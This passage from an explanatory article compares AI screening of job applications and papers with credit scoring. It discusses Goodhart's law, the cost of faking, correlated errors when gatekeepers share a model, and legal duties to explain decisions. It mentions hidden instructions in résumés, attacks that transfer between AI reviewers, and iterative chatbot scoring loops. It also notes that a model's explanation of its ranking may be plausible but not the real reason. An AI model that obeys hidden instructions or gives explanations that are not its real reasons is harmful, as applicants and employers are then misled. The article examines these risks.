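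Frequent updates do defeat some tricks. Neil Gong, one of the researchers behind the hireEZ study, says that hidden instructions would have been completely effective a few years ago. But FICO refits its score to credit files, whereas a developer updates a general model to make it more capable at many tasks, not to fit the records of one employer's hires. An update can therefore leave a preference for polished prose untouched. Attacks tuned on one AI reviewer often work on another, Wang and colleagues note, so keeping the model secret gives limited protection. An employer that rents a screening tool from a vendor may not know when the model underneath has changed. In the Greenhouse survey, 8% of the managers who screen with AI didn't know what it prioritises.

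### Whether anyone sees the outcome

FICO can learn within 24 months whether its predictions were right. Among the AI cases, Freelancer.com has the most similar feedback, because it records whether workers finished their jobs and how employers rated them. Galdin and Silbert used these records to tell that letters had stopped predicting success. But nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The hireEZ records don't show which applicants employers hired.

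A conference cannot check its decisions against outcomes in any reasonable time, because a paper's worth may take years to emerge and colleagues may never agree on it. Most studies of AI reviewers therefore compare them with human reviewers, who also make mistakes. AI reviewers have done badly on direct tests of whether they find errors. On a set of 91 confirmed errors in published papers, no model tested found more than about a fifth. Search engines can record clicks, but if 1% of readers open a cited source, the other 99% leave little evidence of whether the answer was right.

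The effects of Goodhart's law are easier to detect when a scorer has data on outcomes, because it can then be used to check whether an input still predicts them. An employer without that data may see applications improve and conclude that the applicants have improved, even when they haven't.

### What faking costs

In 2023, Freelancer.com's writing tool came with a membership that cost $8.95 a month and allowed 100 bids, or about nine cents a letter for someone who used them all. Renting a single tradeline cost thousands of times as much. Hiding text in a résumé is free, and so is asking a free chatbot to rewrite a summary. Letters that dispute credit records have also become cheaper to produce.

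When faking is cheap, different people gain from it. Cui and colleagues found that workers whose letters were the least tailored before April 2023 improved most with the tool. A rented tradeline also helps people who look worse on paper, but only those with about $1,000 to spare. With the letter tool, price no longer protects the signal by limiting how many people fake it, but it also no longer shuts out the poor.

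Job applicants can also test their revisions for free. A borrower can see the effect of a purchased account only after it reaches the credit file, or through a simulator that covers a fixed list of actions. A job seeker can give a chatbot the advertisement and the résumé, ask for a score, revise and ask again. The chatbot may use the same model as the employer, or a closely related one. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, this kind of loop raised the papers' scores.

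### How many gatekeepers share a model

Nobody has published a count of how many employers rely on the same underlying model, but there are few suppliers. Greenhouse processes about 300 million résumés a year for thousands of firms. One system wrote every AI review at AAAI-26. The search study covers three companies' products.

When organizations share a model, their mistakes become correlated. Suppose a trick fools a model one time in five, and a candidate applies to three employers. If the employers' models fail independently, the trick fools all three less than 1% of the time. If they use the same model in the same way, it fools all three about 20% of the time. An honest applicant whose style the model scores poorly would likewise be rejected by all three. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do, so a conference that replaced three human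 reviewers with three AI reviewers would get fewer than three independent opinions. Credit has the same problem because most big lenders use FICO scores, though not all the same version.

### What the law requires people to explain

US lenders must give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. Employers that turn down applicants and search engines that leave out websites have no general federal duty to do so. Reviewers customarily give authors their reasons.

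The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess individuals' creditworthiness. Providers will have to keep records, allow for human oversight and make the systems resilient to inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would cover hidden text in a résumé. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Peer review and web search are not on the Act's high-risk list.

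The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, though this right will probably have little effect until the high-risk rules apply. EU data protection law already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. But that rule may not cover an employer if a person makes the final choice, as hireEZ says happens in all of its screening decisions.

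Even a willing employer would find it hard to meet the standard that US lenders face. Unlike a credit score, a language model has no list of points for each input, and if an employer asks it why it ranked someone low, its answer will be plausible but may not be the real reason. The bias that Xu and colleagues measured is a likely example, since few rejection letters would tell applicants that they ranked lower because they wrote their summary without a chatbot.
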